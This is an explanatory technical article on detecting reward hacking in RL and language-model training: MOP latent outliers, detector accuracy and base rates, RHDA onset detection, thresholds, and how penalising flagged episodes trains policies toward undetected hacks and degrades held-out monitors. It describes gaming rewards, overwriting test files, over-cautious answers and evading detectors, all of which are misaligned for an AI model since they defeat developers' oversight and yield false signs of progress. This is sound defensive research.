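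The main experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacks if they were excessively cautious, off-target, or wordy and repetitive. The hacked answers were far from the original ones in InfoRM's latent space, while other answers from the same trained policies stayed close. During training with a standard reward model, MOP was low at first and then rose sharply, and GPT-4's ratings of the policies fell late in training.

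The choice of distance and reward model mattered. In a comparison on one model and set of prompts, Euclidean and cosine distance didn't clearly separate the hacked answers. Hacked answers also didn't stand out in the latent space of a standard reward model. A developer therefore has to train a reward model with InfoRM's method, on human preference data, and run every sampled answer through it. If the training run already uses InfoRM for its rewards, this adds little work.

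The researchers also used the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training, and MOP then stayed very low. Because MOP is based on the same distance, the penalty would keep it low even if the policy had found a different way to hack the reward. GPT-4's comparisons of the answers are better evidence, and they also favoured the policies trained with the penalty.

Learning without reward hacking could raise MOP too, because the test detects answers unlike those of the original model, whether they are better or worse. In one dimension, an improvement that moved every answer by two standard deviations would raise MOP from 1% to about 28%. Filtering out irrelevant information doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the latent space keeps information that predicts human preferences. An answer may therefore lie far from the original ones because people would like it much more.

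In the experiments, the answers that GPT-4 labelled normal stayed close to the original ones, so any honest improvement had little effect on MOP. But those policies were learning to be more helpful and less harmful in conversations, which they could already do reasonably well. A policy that learns to solve problems it used to fail could change its answers far more. Before relying on MOP in such a run, a developer could calculate it for a few hundred excellent answers written by experts or a stronger model. If those answers count as outliers, a rise in MOP is not evidence of hacking.

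MOP can also miss hacks that don't show up in the text given to the reward model. If a coding agent overwrites a test file and then writes an ordinary summary of its work, the summary may look just like an honest one. MOP can likewise miss a hack that exploits a feature InfoRM has learned to ignore, because the latent representation then contains no information about that feature.

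## Measured accuracy, base rates and thresholds

The first version of Shihab and colleagues' paper (July 2025) reports the accuracy of each of their six detectors. They trained agents with five algorithms (PPO, SAC, DQN, A3C and Rainbow) in 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid navigation tasks and three environments designed to provoke hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes and judged 21.3% of the labelled episodes to be hacks. The experts agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

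| Detector | What it examines | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of proxy to true reward | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| Proxy optimisation | Correlation of proxy and true reward | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions | 77.6% | 81.2% |
| Wireheading | Unauthorised access to the reward code | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores outside limits from medians and quartiles | 75.1% | 79.8% |
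| Reward tampering | Isolation Forest on ten reward statistics | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| All six combined | | 78.4% | 81.7% |

The two detectors that need only the proxy reward, which look for exploitation patterns and reward tampering, have the lowest precision and recall, and they add little to the combination. All six detectors together have an F1 score of 0.800, which falls to 0.789 without the exploitation detector and 0.792 without the tampering detector. Removing just one of the two detectors that use the true reward lowers the score more, to about 0.758, partly because the hacks those two look for were much more common.

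A developer who has only a reward log might learn more from one of the baselines, a One-Class SVM that used the same ten reward statistics as the tampering detector. It draws a boundary around normal episodes and flags whatever lies outside it, and it reached 68.7% precision and 62.3% recall. An Isolation Forest did slightly better, with 70.1% precision and 64.5% recall. The best baseline was a neural network that learned to reproduce normal sequences of states, actions and rewards, and flagged the episodes it reproduced badly. It reached 72.4% precision and 67.1% recall, but it needed more than a reward log. A random forest trained on the expert labels reached only 61.2% precision and 58.9% recall. It's odd that it did worse than the methods without labels, which suggests that the researchers could have tuned it better.

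The paper also classifies how hacking began. In 67% of cases it emerged gradually, over more than 200 episodes. In 24% it took over within 10 to 20 episodes, and in 9% it came and went. Sudden onsets were more common with A3C (34%), which explores aggressively, and gradual ones with the more conservative SAC (78%). If training runs for language models had a similar split, a detector that responds only to abrupt changes would miss most hacks. But the evidence for the split may be thin, because the 15,247 episodes were spread over 15 environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds for each combination. That is only about 20 episodes per run, very few for distinguishing a 20-episode transition from a 200-episode one.

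### Problems with the figures

The headline figures are for a detector suite with access to the true reward, but they were measured on the episodes that experts labelled. Shihab and colleagues counted each of the other 13,091 episodes as a hack if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, and present the resulting 23.7% hacking frequency over the full dataset as exploratory.

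Even on the labelled episodes, the test was not completely independent of the tuning. The researchers held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm, so the detectors could be tuned on one algorithm playing Breakout and tested on another playing the same game. Testing them on an environment that was not used for tuning would be harder.

The figures for the tampering detector are also hard to reconcile with how it works. Specification gaming, proxy optimisation and objective misalignment made up 89.7% of the labelled hacks. If each hack belongs to one category, that leaves about 47 episodes for tampering, exploitation and wireheading together. The tampering detector's threshold flags 10% of its training episodes. If it had also flagged 10% of the 2,156 labelled episodes, or 216, its precision could not have exceeded 47/216, or 22%. To reach 72.1%, it would have had to flag only about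 2% of them.

The combined results have a similar problem. Of the 2,156 episodes, 459 were hacks. A recall of 81.7% means that the suite flagged 375 of those, and a precision of 78.4% means that it flagged 478 episodes altogether. The remaining 103 alarms came from the 1,697 honest episodes, which gives a false positive rate of 6.1%. For a detector that only answers yes or no, AUROC is

(1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2

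or 0.878 here. Scores normally do better than yes/no verdicts, because the verdicts throw information away. Yet the paper gives the suite's AUROC as 0.808 in a table and 0.863 in a figure. Neither matches the other, and both are below 0.878. One possible explanation is that the test contained a higher share of hacks than 21.3%. If 47% of the tested episodes were hacks, the yes/no verdicts would have an AUROC of 0.808, but the false positive rate would then be 20%.

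The paper's revision is another reason to doubt its accuracy figures. In January 2026 the same three researchers gave it a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, and a new method, but kept the same overall precision and recall for games and simulated robots. Two such different methods would be very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point on both measures, so a developer shouldn't rely on these figures for either method.

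### Precision when hacks are rare

Even if the figures are right, they depend on how common hacking is. If h is the hack rate, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

The next table applies the suite's recall of 81.7% and false positive rate of 6.1% to a training step with 768 episodes.

| Hack rate | Hacks flagged | Honest episodes flagged | Precision |
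|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 134 | 37 | 78% |
| 10% | 63 | 42 | 60% |
| 1% | 6.3 | 46 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 47 | 1.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but the number of hacks falls while the number of false alarms barely changes. At a hack rate of 1%, about seven of every eight alarms are false, and this is the stage when a developer would most like to stop the hack. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it compares one hack with one honest episode, however rare hacks are.

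A different false positive rate would change the table considerably. In three simulated applications (a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot), Shihab and colleagues report a precision of 79.8% and a recall of 80.1%, with hack rates between 11.6% and 18.7%. Those figures imply a false positive rate between 2.7% and 4.7%. If 1% of episodes are hacks, precision would be 23% at a false positive rate of 2.7%, and 4% at the 20% rate that the lower AUROC suggests.

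For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.8% at a hack rate of 1%, and about 0.08% at a hack rate of 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate as low as 0.08% takes a lot of data. If a detector raised no alarms on the 1,697 honest episodes in this study, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.18% at 95% confidence.

Individually unreliable alarms can still be informative in bulk. The share of episodes that the detector flags is a = hr + (1 − h)f, and solving for h gives

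h = (a − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the detector flags 9% of a batch, the estimated hack rate is (0.09 − 0.061)/(0.817 − 0.061), or 3.8%. A hack rate of 1% would raise the share flagged from 6.1% to 6.9%. That increase is less than one standard error in a single step, but about four standard errors over 20 steps if the episodes are independent.

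But this works only if the false positive rate, f, stays constant. If honest learning makes legitimate rewards slightly more unusual and f drifts from 6.1% to 6.9%, the formula gives the same estimate of 1% even with no hacking.

### Finding when hacking began

In rubric-based training, a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria. This suits tasks that a program can't check, such as giving health advice, but the policy can learn to exploit the judge's preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions with planted preferences. One judge graded the answers, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if an answer had a particular feature: certain words, a certain layout, a reassuring tone or praise for itself. Each run had one of these bonuses, and the policy learned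 to exploit it in six of the eight runs.

Because the researchers recorded the bonus separately, they could identify when hacking began. They looked for the first step at which the bonus had raised the average reward by about 0.1 and the feature appeared in a substantial share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the bonus and from 15% to 30% for the feature, and used the most common result as the reference onset. The six onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. The thresholds made little difference for some runs, but for the layout bonus the onset varied from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds used.

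The Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) then had to find these onsets from the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, without knowing about the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and writes Python code to measure how often the shortcut occurs. The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on several models. They also tested a simpler monitor that read three answers, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

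| Detector | Runs detected | Total error in the onset, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 6 of 6 | 420 |
| Transcript monitor without scores | 3 of 6 | 217 (three runs) |
| Transcript monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 (three runs) |

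The best version of RHDA was off by 20 steps on average. Most of its error came from the run with the layout bonus, where it was off by 82 steps but the onset is uncertain. RHDA did better than Claude Code with the same underlying model, so its specialised tools and procedure seem to have helped, although more than half of Claude Code's error came from a single run.

These results show how well a detector can reconstruct a hack after the run. RHDA had the whole log, including the late steps when the shortcut was widespread, and had no limit on tool calls. A detector that runs during training has to recognise the shortcut while it is still rare. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't measure how often RHDA would report an onset in a clean run. At a low base rate of hacking, that false positive rate would matter more than an error of 20 steps.

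A detector can estimate the onset of a hack accurately and still misidentify the hack. In the self-praise run on instruction following, Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus missed the onset by only 12 steps, but it identified the hack as the structure of the answers rather than self-praise.

Comparing the two transcript monitors directly tests what the reward adds, because they used the same model, instructions and sampling schedule, and only one was given the scores. Both detected the same three runs, all on instruction following, and missed the same three on health questions. In all three detected runs, the monitor with the scores had worse onset estimates, by 42, 21 and 20 steps. This is no evidence that the scores helped with timing. It is weak evidence that they made timing worse, since all three estimates would get worse by chance one time in eight if the scores made no difference.

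Scores may have helped the monitor identify the hack. In the instruction-following run that rewarded certain words, the monitor attributed the hack to a structural template when it had no scores, but correctly identified repeated phrases containing the word "empower" when it had them.

The comparison tests only individual scores, though. The monitor judged each checkpoint separately, so it couldn't detect that answers with a certain phrase had begun to score higher than others. It also read only three answers per checkpoint. If 20% of the answers contain the shortcut, there is a 51% chance that none of the three does. RHDA could compare scores across the whole run, but it could also compare the answers, so its better results don't show how much the scores contributed.

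### Choosing a threshold

Shihab and colleagues recommend choosing a detector's threshold according to the relative costs of false alarms and missed hacks. Let p be the probability that a particular episode is a hack, given what the detector found. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring a hack is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, which means

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

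If missing a hack is 50 times as bad as reading an honest episode, a developer should read any episode whose probability of being a hack is above 1/51, or about 2%. A flagged episode is therefore worth reading when 1% of episodes are hacks, because its probability of being one is 12%, but not when 0.1% are hacks, because the probability is then 1.3%.

Shihab and colleagues estimate that raising their suite's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase precision to between 85% and 90% and reduce recall to between 65% and 70%. The midpoints imply a false positive rate of about 2.6%, down from 6.1%. At a hack rate of 1%, the stricter threshold would produce about 34 fewer false alarms per 1,000 episodes and miss 1.4 more hacks. The original threshold is therefore better only if a missed hack is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. At the study's hack rate of 21.3%, it is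 better whenever a missed hack is at least 0.9 times as bad. A threshold chosen on a dataset where hacks are common will usually be too lenient for the start of a training run, when hacks are rare.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. Reading an episode takes a few minutes, while pausing a large run leaves expensive computers idle. If pausing wrongly is four times as bad as continuing to train on a hack, the developer should pause only when the probability of hacking is above 80%. So it makes sense to set a low threshold for reading episodes, and to decide whether to pause after reading them.

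Missing some episodes of a hack is also less serious than missing the hack entirely. At a hack rate of 1%, a step with 768 episodes contains about eight hacked episodes, and catching one may be enough to find the loophole. If the detector had an independent 18% chance of missing each one, it would almost never miss all eight. But episodes with the same hack tend to earn similar rewards, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the others. Recall measured over episodes therefore doesn't show how many kinds of hack a detector would miss entirely.

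### Reading episodes with and without an alarm

An alarm that is usually wrong can still save a lot of reading. If a share q of the episodes in a pool are hacks, the number a developer has to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − q)

With the suite's published recall and false positive rate, the numbers are as follows.

| Hack rate | Reading at random | Reading flagged episodes |
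|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 13 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 225 |

At ten minutes per episode, reading 24 episodes takes four hours and reading 299 takes 50 hours. The alarm cuts reading time by a factor of about 12, even though 88% of the episodes it flags contain no reward hacking.

Detectors such as CUSUM flag a change in the mean but don't identify the episodes responsible. The size of the change still helps the developer decide how many episodes to read. Suppose the success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40. If a hack caused the whole rise, at least a quarter (0.10/0.40) of the current passes are hacks. If a developer reads 11 randomly chosen passes and all of them are honest, a hack is unlikely to have caused the whole rise, though it could have caused part of it.

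People reviewing an episode may be too ready to see a hack in it if they know a detector flagged it. To check RHDA's reference onsets, five members of the team that built it labelled 120 answers in random order, without seeing the reward or the training step. Two labellers gave the same answer the same label 85% of the time, on a three-level scale. A developer can do something similar by mixing flagged and unflagged episodes and hiding which ones were flagged.

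Developers also need to read unflagged episodes because they can't estimate recall from flagged episodes alone. If a hack occurs in 5% of episodes and never triggers the detector, reading flagged episodes won't reveal it, but a random sample of 59 episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Reading three random episodes per step reaches that sample size in 20 steps.

A developer can combine the two samples to estimate the total hack rate. Suppose the detector flags 53 of 768 episodes. The developer reads 24 of those and finds 3 hacks, then reads 60 unflagged episodes and finds none. The flagged episodes contribute (53/768) × (3/24), or 0.9%, to the estimated hack rate. The unflagged episodes contribute nothing to the estimate, but with only 60 read, hacks among them could still amount to about 4.5% of the batch at 95% confidence. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from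 the unflagged episodes, so reading more of them would improve the estimate most.

During training, random samples also provide fresh honest episodes, which the developer can use to remeasure the false positive rate as the policy changes.

### When the detector affects the reward

A developer might try to stop hacking automatically by subtracting a penalty from the reward of each episode the detector flags. Training then favours any behaviour that earns a high reward without being flagged, including both honest work and hacks that the detector misses.

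Suppose 8% of episodes use a hack that the detector always catches, and 2% use one that it never catches, so its recall is 80%. If training then penalises the episodes that the detector flags, the first hack might fall to 0.1% of episodes while the second, which still earns its full reward, spreads to 10%. The hack rate is almost the same as before, but recall has dropped to 1%. Because true alarms have nearly disappeared, someone who looked only at the alarms would think the penalty had worked. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the detector, because the penalty makes the first hack less common than the second.

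Reward statistics are especially easy to avoid in this way. In the earlier example with an upper fence of 0.97, only 7% of the hacks exceeded the fence. Penalising those would leave the other 93% with their full reward and train the policy towards hacks that score slightly lower. Discarding flagged episodes before the update has a similar effect, because only the unflagged hacks can then receive a positive advantage.

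Shihab and colleagues expect their methods to do worse in production, partly because agents can learn to evade detectors. Training doesn't directly push agents toward evasion if developers use alarms only to decide which episodes to read. Fixing each loophole that an alarm reveals still selects for loopholes that raise no alarm, but far more slowly than using the alarms at every training step would.

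Another precaution is to keep a second, held-out detector that never affects the reward. Researchers at Aether Research tested whether this is enough in preliminary experiments, described in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and monitors, which are language models that read a policy's output. Training against a monitor sometimes made a held-out deception probe less accurate, and training against the probe sometimes made a held-out monitor less accurate. The researchers recommend relying on a held-out detector only when there is a theoretical or empirical reason to expect that it won't degrade. For a reward-based detector, a developer could get empirical evidence by checking its recall on newly labelled hacks from the current policy, including some found by reading randomly chosen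 outputs.
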